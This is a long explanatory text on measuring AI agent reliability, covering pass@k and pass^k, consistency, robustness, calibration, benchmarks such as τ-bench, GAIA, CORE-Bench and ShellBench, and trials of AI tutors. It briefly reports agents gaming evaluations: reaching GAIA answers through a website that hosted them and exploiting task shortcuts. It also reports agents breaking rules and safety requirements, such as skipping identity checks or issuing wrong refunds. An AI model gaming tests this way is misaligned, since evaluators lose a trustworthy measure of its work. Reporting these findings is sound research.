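An AI agent can complete a task on one run and fail it on the next, even with the same model, harness and instructions. A benchmark that runs each task once can't detect this. Suppose the two agents with equal scores in the earlier example each complete 80% of a company's 100 standard tasks. The first always completes the same 80 and fails the other 20. The second has an 80% chance of success on every task each time.

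Two measures tell these agents apart. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent's score is the average of these values over all the tasks.

| | Agent with fixed failures | Agent with random failures |
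|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |

The agent that fails at random is better if somebody can easily recognise a correct result, because repeating each task until the result passes takes only 1.25 attempts on average. It is worse if nobody checks the results, because the company cannot safely leave any task to it.

Averaging across tasks has to come last. Raising the average success rate of 80% to the fifth power gives 33% for both agents, which is far too low for the one that always fails the same tasks.

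Real agents fall between these extremes. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five repeated runs of one of Anthropic's Sonnet models on 87 tasks. The model passed 19% of individual runs. It passed 24 tasks (28%) at least once, but only 12 (14%) every time. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have passed about 66% of them at least once and almost none every time. Most of its failures were therefore on tasks it failed in every run, but it passed half of the 24 tasks only some of the time.

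### Why more runs can't replace more tasks

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out how precisely a benchmark measures an agent's average success rate. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the estimate is

(τ² + w/N) / M

Here τ² is the variance in the true probability of success between tasks, and w is the average variance between runs on the same task. Extra runs shrink only the second term. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. The standard errors for the two 80% agents are as follows.

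| Test | Fixed failures | Random failures |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tasks, one run each | 8 points | 8 points |
| 25 tasks, five runs each | 8 points | 3.6 points |
| 125 tasks, one run each | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |

For the agent with fixed failures, four of every five runs in the middle row repeat a result the tester already has. A tester who wants only the average would do better to use those runs on new tasks. But only repeated runs show whether an agent's failures are fixed, so a useful test needs both new tasks and repeated runs. Neither helps if the tasks are unlike the work the agent will do.

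### A profile with four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues define reliability broadly and divide it into twelve measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They took these four groups from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. The 2026 survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* uses the same four groups and adds recoverability and governability for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory.

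Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task agree. If p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task scores

(2p̂ − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The agent with fixed failures therefore scores 1, while the agent with random failures has a true score of 0.36. Five runs would flatter it, because a third of its tasks would succeed five times by luck, and its measured score would average 0.49.

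Other measures of consistency compare what the agent did and how much computing it used. Suppose a coding agent searches, reads, edits and tests on one run, and reads, searches, edits and tests on the next. The agent scores 1 for its mix of actions because both runs contain the same ones. It scores 0.5 for order because turning one sequence into the other means changing two of the four actions.

The robustness ratio is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its accuracy under normal conditions. If an agent completes 80% of tasks as originally worded and 68% when reworded, its ratio is 68/80, or 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues calculate separate ratios for reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats.

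Predictability depends on the confidence that an agent states. Suppose an agent says it is 90% sure of five results, three of which are right, and 50% sure of five others, two of which are right. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate, weighted by the size of each group:

5/10 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 5/10 × |0.4 − 0.5| = 0.20

The Brier score is the average, over individual results, of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Each of the three successes at 90% adds 0.01, each of the two failures at 90% adds 0.81, and each of the five results at 50% adds 0.25, so the average is 0.29. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the calibration error and the Brier score from 1 so that higher is better, which gives this agent 0.80 for calibration and 0.71 for the Brier score. They measure discrimination by the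 area under the curve, the measure used for the sepsis alarm, and this agent's is 0.60.

An agent's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, meaning they don't separate its successes from its failures. If the agent with random failures said "80%" about every task, its calibration would be perfect, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone choose which results to check.

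The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An airline's agent that skips the identity check breaks a rule even if the caller turns out to be the account holder, because someone who guessed a booking reference could get through the same way.

### What 15 models scored

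Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

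The researchers ran each task five times, wrote five rewordings of it, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. An older model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

The latest version of the paper also fixes two problems. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents had been able to reach GAIA's answers, in some cases by going straight to a website that hosted them. The original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task whose runs did not all have the same outcome. The team's blog post about the first version used that formula and reported outcome consistency of 30 to 75%. With the corrected formula and some newer models, the averages over both benchmarks range from 55 to 87%.

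The tracker's profiles of two OpenAI models, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, show what changed over four months of progress.

| | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
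| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Brier score (subtracted from 1) | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Tasks with no broken rule | 95% | 94% |
| Overall reliability (without safety) | 0.81 | 0.89 |

On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was no more reliable than its predecessor. Its consistency was 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents can be more consistent on τ-bench because it allows only a narrow set of actions, whereas they can research a GAIA question in many ways.

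In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that agents across all the models chose similar actions from run to run but varied more in the order they took them. Agents that used the same tools in the same order on every run got 90% of results right, against 61% for those that varied more. Differences in the details agents passed to the tools had no clear link with success. This doesn't prove that a stable order causes success, because an easy task may have both one obvious route and a high success rate.

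Calibration has improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but has stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Recent models break fewer rules than early ones. The most common violations are wrong charges and refunds. Rare violations can still be serious. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6% of its τ-bench tasks, and those violations had an average severity of 0.6, between medium and high.

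Rabanser and colleagues contrast fast gains in accuracy with slow gains in reliability, but this contrast depends partly on the scale used. The tracker's lowest-ranked agent completes 17% of tasks and has a reliability of 0.69, while the top agent completes 75% and has a reliability of 0.87. The top agent's failure rate is 70% lower and its shortfall from perfect reliability is 58% lower, so reliability still lags, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores.

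The Brier score also rises with accuracy, even if an agent gets no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. An agent that completes 79.5% of tasks and always reports 79.5% confidence would score 0.837. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844, so its high predictability score reflects little more than an accurate estimate of its average success rate.

### Faults and rewording

Agents coped better with broken tools than with reworded instructions. Twelve of the 15 agents had a fault ratio of at least 0.95, but only two had a rewording ratio that high, and the rewording ratios ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. This is the most surprising result, because one would expect a server error to do more damage than changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

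This may be partly because the faults were mild. The test software made 20% of tool calls fail, but in the published pseudocode it then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent. In a task with 20 calls, the agent has roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing any error, and it can often retry the call itself. The researchers say that their faults and format changes cover only a small part of what happens in real use.

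The rewordings were also less neutral than the word suggests. GPT-4o wrote them in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work them out. Another rewording may lose information, and the agent would then fail because the question was incomplete.

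Even so, the weakness matters to anyone whose customers write their own requests. It appeared mainly on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may follow a different line of research from the start. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little performance. A company could reduce the problem by having users fill in a form, which limits how much their requests vary.

Rabanser and colleagues tested each kind of disturbance separately, but disturbances can coincide, as when a hurried customer writes in while a server is failing. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) varies the number of repeated runs, the size of the changes to the task and the rate of faults together, so that a tester can see whether the disturbances make each other worse.

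### Research code in new disciplines

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied some of the same measures to agents that complete nearly all their tasks. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data behind a published study and has to install the software, run the analysis and answer questions about the results.

The researchers read the records of successful agents and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts. In one task, the agent had to give the label of the blue line in a graph, which it could guess from the plotting software's default colours without drawing the graph. Weaker agents had never got far enough to expose these faults. The corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks from computer science, social science and medicine.

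A second set, CORE-Bench OOD (for "out of distribution"), has 19 tasks, 17 of them from engineering, physics and economics. The table shows results for OpenAI models run in Codex CLI, the company's own harness.

| Model | CORE-Bench v1.1 | CORE-Bench OOD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.2% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 97.4% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 89.5% |

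The agents also succeeded in the new disciplines, which is good evidence that they had not merely adapted to the original fields, but their success rate may still have dropped moderately. With 19 tasks, one failure lowers the score by about five percentage points, and a score of 89.5% is compatible with a true rate from 69 to 97%. The researchers also removed five tasks after examining ones that these agents had failed, which tends to raise scores. The format stayed the same, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of research work.

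Nadgir and colleagues then ran five of the agents another five times. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, both in their results and in how much text they processed. The consistency in results is partly arithmetic, because an agent that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary. An agent with average success rate a can't have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0 at a success rate of 50% but 0.74 at 93%.

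The agents succeeded 93% of the time but on average gave themselves a 32% chance of being right. An agent's stated confidence fell as more of its commands produced errors, but these errors are routine when installing old research software and were unrelated to whether the final answer was right. No agent's confidence separated successes from failures better than guessing.

On τ-bench, by contrast, Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence in nearly all models. An agent that is underconfident on one kind of work may therefore be overconfident on another. Underconfidence like that on CORE-Bench is easy to correct on average by treating every "32%" as "93%". But this doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so it doesn't help anybody find the 7% that are wrong.

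### The same model in different harnesses

Nadgir and colleagues also moved three models between harnesses. CORE-Agent and OpenCode are open-source harnesses that accept models from different companies.

| Model | Developer's own harness | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 84.6% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |

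CORE-Agent was the worst choice for GPT-5.4 and the best for Opus 4.6, so no ranking of these harnesses holds for every model. The comparison is not entirely fair because the researchers used different reasoning settings in some runs, and CORE-Agent allowed five hours for each task while the others allowed 45 minutes. Across the two Claude models, five of the seven failures in Anthropic's harness were timeouts.

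However, extra time can't explain why GPT-5.4 did so badly in CORE-Agent. In that harness it took 56% of its answers from a picture of a graph, compared with 1% in Codex CLI, where it usually read the program's text output. Across the models, agents that resorted to a picture after abandoning the original code were right only about half the time. Harnesses in which agents fixed the specific fault in the old code did much better than those in which they rewrote it. Direct fixes led to a correct answer 95% of the time, against 68% for rewrites.

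Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both the OpenCode and CORE-Agent harnesses, but it solved 12 of the 39 tasks in only one of the two. Ordinary variation between runs probably accounts for some of these differences, because the model attempted each task only once in each harness.

Even updating a harness can change an agent's results. GPT-5.1 was about 40% more accurate in version 0.122 of Codex CLI than in version 0.130, where it issued fewer commands and wrote about a quarter as much. A company that measured the agent's reliability in the older version could not have relied on those figures after installing the newer one.

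### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that separate measures of reliability will become unnecessary only if agents become perfectly accurate. A perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim complete confidence every time, which is why some people expect better models to remove the need for these measures. But agents are still some way from perfect on realistic work, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. As long as agents fail, it matters whether they fail on the same tasks each time or on different ones.

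The evidence on consistency supports the objection more than this reply suggests. In the tracker, the four most accurate agents also have the highest outcome consistency, from 0.81 to 0.87. The least accurate agent comes fifth, with 0.80, because it fails most tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, but some of that consistency comes from repeatedly failing the same tasks, which is of little use to a customer.

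*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, on finding the root cause of faults, with three runs per case. With the stronger model, the share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, while the share solved in some runs but not all fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. The stronger model mainly improved on the weaker one by reliably solving cases that the weaker one solved only some of the time.

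Discrimination is an agent's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The CORE-Bench agents were right 93% of the time but lacked this ability. On GAIA, some of the newest models discriminated worse than older ones. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be just as hard to find. How much this matters depends on the consequences of a mistake.

In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues also concede that although reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, its progress isn't necessarily slow. If the trend in their first results continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. They don't expect this because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be as hard as the last, much as Karpathy says of driverless cars. Their study ends with models from May 2026, so it doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or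 Claude Fable 5.2.

### When variation is useful

Consistency isn't always desirable. A writing assistant shouldn't produce the same story every time, and a brainstorming tool should offer new ideas when asked again. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and advise users to leave out or reinterpret any measure that conflicts with the tool's purpose. They also suggest that an agent could try different strategies during development and then follow a fixed plan in use.

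Varied attempts are also useful in factual work, as long as somebody can test the results. Pass@5 is the relevant measure for a programmer who asks for five solutions and keeps one that passes a good test. An agent that makes the same mistake five times wastes four attempts. An airline needs its agent to treat customers in the same position alike, so the relevant measure there is pass^k. If the agent grants a refund to one customer and refuses it to another, the airline can't treat the first answer as a draft, and it may face legal claims.

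The study's settings probably make agents look more consistent than some users will find them. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where they could. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the hardware. Developers who raise the temperature to get the best accuracy may see more disagreement between runs.

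### Handing over the right tasks

An agent that sometimes fails can still be safe to use if it passes the right tasks to a person. Suppose an agent would complete 80 of 100 tasks, and the company gives its staff the 20 on which the agent states the lowest confidence. If those are exactly the 20 tasks it would fail, the agent gets the other 80 right. If its confidence is no better than guessing, the 20 tasks include, on average, 16 that it would have completed. The agent then gets 64 of the remaining 80 right, so its success rate is still 80%.

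Current agents are much closer to guessing than to perfection at telling their successes from their failures. GPT-5.5 had a discrimination of 0.72 on τ-bench. If the confidence scores of successes and failures each follow a bell curve of the same width, handing over a fifth of the tasks raises success on the rest from 80% to only 85%. To reach 95.2%, the success rate at which the office model breaks even without supervision, the company would have to hand over 88% of the tasks, compared with 33% if discrimination were 0.90. A modest improvement in discrimination could therefore allow more work to be automated than a gain of several points in accuracy.

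The figure of 0.72 is a rough estimate, because an agent that completes four fifths of 26 tasks provides only about five tasks' worth of failures. When Rabanser and colleagues calculated how accuracy changes as agents drop their least confident answers, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gained even modestly on τ-bench. Most models gained something on GAIA, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Opus 4.5 did best.

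For this purpose, a company needs good discrimination more than good calibration. It can let the agent handle the half of the tasks it is most confident about and review the rest, even if every stated percentage is too high, because the choice depends only on how the tasks rank by confidence. Calibration matters when the company sets a fixed cut-off. In one of the paper's illustrations, a team blocks any software change that an agent is more than 85% sure contains a bug. When the agent reports 90% confidence, it is right only 55% of the time, so the rule blocks dozens of sound changes.

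Agents could also use better evidence than their self-assessments, such as a separate model's review of the whole record of a run, or predictions from a program that a developer has trained on past runs to predict failures. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent because ordinary customers can do that with any commercial model, without the extra cost or past results that the alternatives need.

They asked the agent for its confidence only after it had finished. That is early enough to hold back a report or a piece of code for review, but an airline's agent may already have cancelled a booking by mistake. To prevent this, the airline has to ask before the agent acts, when the agent has seen less of the evidence.

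## Results from office work, freelance projects and classrooms

In November 2026 the OpenClaw Foundation and several partners launched ShellBench, a benchmark of 100 everyday tasks modelled on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reported 53,100 runs with 12 models, the best of which failed about four runs in ten. In December *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) extended the study to 84,600 runs and 19 models. All but one of the models ran in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at every task in each setting.

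### Everyday tasks in untidy folders

A typical request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files, including emails, receipts, spreadsheets and saved web pages. Some files are out of date, and some are phishing emails. An agent passes only if it meets every requirement of the task, including any safety requirements, such as keeping private details out of a reply. The table gives averages over the five harnesses for some of the models.

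| Model | Single attempts passed | Tasks passed on all three attempts | Correct runs that failed a safety requirement | Estimated cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 6.5% | $1.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 6.8% | $0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 7.1% | $0.19 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% | 4.2% | $0.56 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 13.8% | $0.46 |
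| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 14.2% | $0.32 |

GPT-6 Astra passed at least one of three attempts on 75.1% of tasks and all three on about 49%. It failed every attempt on about a quarter of tasks and had mixed results on the rest. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have passed 95% at least once and only 24% every time. Many of its failures are therefore predictable, because they recur on the same tasks. Both pass rates describe the same three attempts, so the agent did not get worse, although *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) described them as a fall in accuracy when the test was repeated.

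Results also depend on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 66.4% of attempts at its highest level of effort, and 70% in Pi, the harness in which it did best. With the right setup, the best agents fail about 30% of attempts.

Across all models, 17.1% of runs failed a safety requirement, as did 11.2% of otherwise correct runs. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) put the overall rate at 15.7% for November, before several models with worse safety records were added to the study. Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra passed almost equally often, but Gemini's correct runs failed a safety requirement three times as often. A user could easily miss such a failure, because the answer itself is right.

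These figures count unmet requirements, and many of those would do no harm. In one task, 646 of 846 runs failed because the proposed plan didn't properly cover a child's school pickup, and an agent could fail this way just by not mentioning the pickup. A task about freight charges is more worrying, since 340 of 846 runs failed a requirement not to recommend a duplicate payment, a wrong total or an early release of charges. The judge was an AI model, and it may have been too strict about safety. When people checked a sample of its decisions, they agreed with 81 of its 84 safety passes but only 10 of its 17 safety failures.

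### When a correct answer still fails

In another task, the agent had to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files that settled the budget and timing. It had to notice, for example, that a restaurant listed as open had a private party that evening. The agent chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 runs, but met all nine requirements in only 220. In another 518, it failed only because it did not name the right sources.

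The person had asked for those sources, so leaving them out was a failure. But the same results can be much more useful to some users than to others. Someone who only wanted dinner would have been satisfied 98% of the time, and someone who had to justify an expense claim 26% of the time.

The agents coped with an unfamiliar folder and conflicting records but then failed to follow a plain instruction, so this was not mainly a failure to generalise. Rubio-Licht reports that about half of all failures involved omitted information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it. A developer might fix many of these cases with little work by adding a required field for sources to the answer, without improving the model.

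Strict scoring also gives agents lower scores than partial credit does. An agent that meets each of eight requirements 94% of the time, independently, would average 94% with partial credit but meet all eight on only 61% of tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on regular work at the research organisation Epoch, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring rubric, which doesn't mean that Epoch could have used 65% of the work without changes.

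### Professional assignments and freelance projects

Longer professional assignments are harder for AI systems. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley collected 1,490 assignments from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries for a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. The work included legal filings, financial models and designs for manufactured parts, and most assignments would take a person between hours and weeks. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), the best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, completed 26.2% of them, with no partial credit. On the hardest assignments it completed 8.6%, and the average for all systems was 2.6%. Using more computing did not solve the problem, and one setup that used $630 worth succeeded only 2.9% of the time.

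The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release in October 2025 to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, which many news reports repeated, covered only 218 of the 240 projects.

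Both sets of results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which would probably do better. The comparison between models on the Remote Labor Index also favours Fable 5, because its budget limit was $150 per project and the limit for the others was $50.

A low success rate can still be worthwhile if attempts and checks are cheap. The Decoder puts the total value of the 240 projects at $144,000, or $600 each on average. If Fable 5 used the full $150 limit on every project, each accepted one would cost about $950. Many runs cost less than the limit, but the client would also have to inspect about six deliverables for each one worth accepting. Using Fable 5 could therefore save money on the kinds of project it usually gets right, but probably not on a random mixture.

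Checking the work also takes skill. One project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture would have accepted work that a builder couldn't use.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The researchers set the judge's threshold so that its acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then used the judge on two newer models.

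| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, but its threshold did not work for output that looked better than anything used to set it. Hospitals had the same problem with Epic's sepsis alarm, when a threshold that suited one health system did not suit another. A company that uses an AI judge to approve work would need to recheck the judge against human reviewers whenever the company changes the model doing the work.

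### What a time horizon measures

To estimate a model's 50% time horizon, METR has it attempt every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the time the task takes a skilled person. The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%.

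Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would still fail half of the tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean it can safely work on them alone. We also can't tell from the horizon whether the agent fails the same tasks every time.

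A model's time horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a β of about 0.81. On the same curve, GPT-5 would reach 95.2% success only on tasks of about three and a half minutes. That is the rate at which the office model in the earlier example broke even unattended.

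If today's best models had a curve of the same shape, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to about 4.9 hours at 80% success and 41 minutes at 95.2%. These estimates are rough because newer models may have steeper or flatter curves, and the curve may not fit short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Giving an agent a three-minute task instead of a half-hour one may therefore barely improve its chances of success.

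The horizons are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR then had few very long tasks, though it has since added more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR's figures are therefore better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of which tasks to give them.

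Time horizons also apply mainly to software. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that took people longer. They could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finished hours of coding in minutes. METR's own results were weaker on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. A company can't use a horizon measured on software to plan work in its legal or design department.

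### Three trials of AI tutors

Unlike benchmarks, which measure what an AI system produces, a trial in a school can measure whether anyone benefits from it. Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had very different results.

| Setting | How students got the tutor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schools in Sierra Leone | Teachers led its use for eight weeks | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
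| 18 middle schools in Tennessee | It came with Khan Academy's exercises, and students seldom used it | Small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor |
| Courses with 30 instructors at a US university | Some sections of a course had access | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 would move the same student to about the 36th. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind (2026) equated the gain there with more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained the most. The tutor was Google's own Gemini, so the company had an interest in the result.

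The Sierra Leone trial measured the combined effect of a tutor and lessons in which teachers organised its use, so it doesn't show what students would have gained from the tutor alone. The Tennessee trial, described in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), mostly measured the effect of making a tutor available, so it couldn't show whether the tutor itself was excellent or useless. If one student in ten used it enough to gain 0.26 standard deviations and the others gained nothing, the average gain would be only 0.026, which is very hard to distinguish from zero.

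*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) reports that an AI tutor lowered university students' grades. This result is harder to explain by lack of use, because a tutor that students ignored should not have lowered their grades. Students may have let the tutor do work they would otherwise have learned from, in which case it could have done harm even if it answered every question correctly. But the fall in grades alone can't establish this explanation.

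The studies in Sierra Leone and America differed in their products, students' ages, subjects and measures of success, so they don't show that the same AI tutor works in one country and fails in the other. To separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of how people used it, researchers would have to test the same product in several places and, in each, randomly assign some classes to teacher-led use and others to access alone. If teacher-led use helped everywhere and access alone helped nowhere, the teaching arrangement would explain most of the difference.

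### The claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail

*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by Challapally and colleagues at MIT's Project NANDA, said that 95% of organisations were getting no return from their investments in generative AI. Many people who think that companies struggle to benefit from AI cite this figure. News coverage turned it into a claim that 95% of AI pilots fail.

The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They estimated that 60% of organisations had considered an AI tool built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. On those figures, the failure rate among organisations that ran a pilot was 75%. The 95% of organisations without such a tool in successful use includes 40% that never considered one and another 40% that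 considered one but didn't pilot it.

General-purpose chatbots did much better. About 40% of organisations deployed them. The researchers also found that employees at most companies used their own AI accounts for work. Any time this saved would not have appeared as a return on the company's official project.

To count as a success, a tool had to produce a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, but the evidence for this was what users or executives said, not company accounts. A project that needed a year to show results could also count as a failure. If the 5% came from the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents about three of them. Even if those organisations had been a random sample, which they were not, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

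The report is therefore reasonable evidence that many early projects disappointed their owners, but it doesn't establish a failure rate for pilots, and it describes tools from the first half of 2025. Its explanation is more useful than its headline figure. The people interviewed complained that the tools didn't remember feedback or adjust to how their company worked, which in the terms used here is a lack of adaptability. Project NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, so it stood to benefit from this diagnosis too.

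### Whether adoption and workflow matter more

People who doubt the importance of generalisation argue that a system's value depends mostly on whether people use it, how they fit it into their work and what they gain from using it well. The Tennessee trial supports this view, because a tutor can't help students who don't open it, however well it teaches. So does the sepsis alarm, which scored poorly elsewhere but helped patients in MetroHealth's trial when it alerted pharmacists as well as doctors. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This suggests that some clients are reorganising work around AI instead of handing over whole projects, although OpenAI benefits from that conclusion.

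However, adoption and workflow affect value in different ways. Suppose an office tool saves ten minutes when it is right and wastes twenty when it is wrong. At a success rate of 60%, it loses an average of two minutes per use, so wider adoption increases the loss. At 80%, it saves an average of four minutes per use, and wider adoption is worth paying for. Changing the workflow can also make the tool worthwhile at 60%. If staff catch each error early, so that it wastes five minutes instead of twenty, the tool again saves an average of four minutes per use.

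A better workflow can't make every system useful. If the tool were right only 20% of the time, users would lose two minutes per use even with the early check. In ShellBench, the choice of model also mattered much more than the choice of harness for most buyers. Within a single harness, the best and worst models were typically 48 percentage points apart, while moving one model between harnesses typically changed its score by 8. Among the five best models, though, the gaps were 8 points between models and 10 between harnesses. A buyer choosing among the leading models may therefore gain as much from improving the setup as from switching models.

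The two explanations overlap, because poor generalisation can cause poor adoption. Employees who have to correct a tool whenever a customer asks for something unusual may reasonably stop using it. A manager who sees only the usage figures might pay for training and publicity, even though the staff have judged the tool correctly. Comparing how often employees use it for routine and unusual requests would help identify the cause. If they use it for routine requests but avoid it for unusual ones, more publicity is unlikely to help.

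## A test programme for a system about to be deployed

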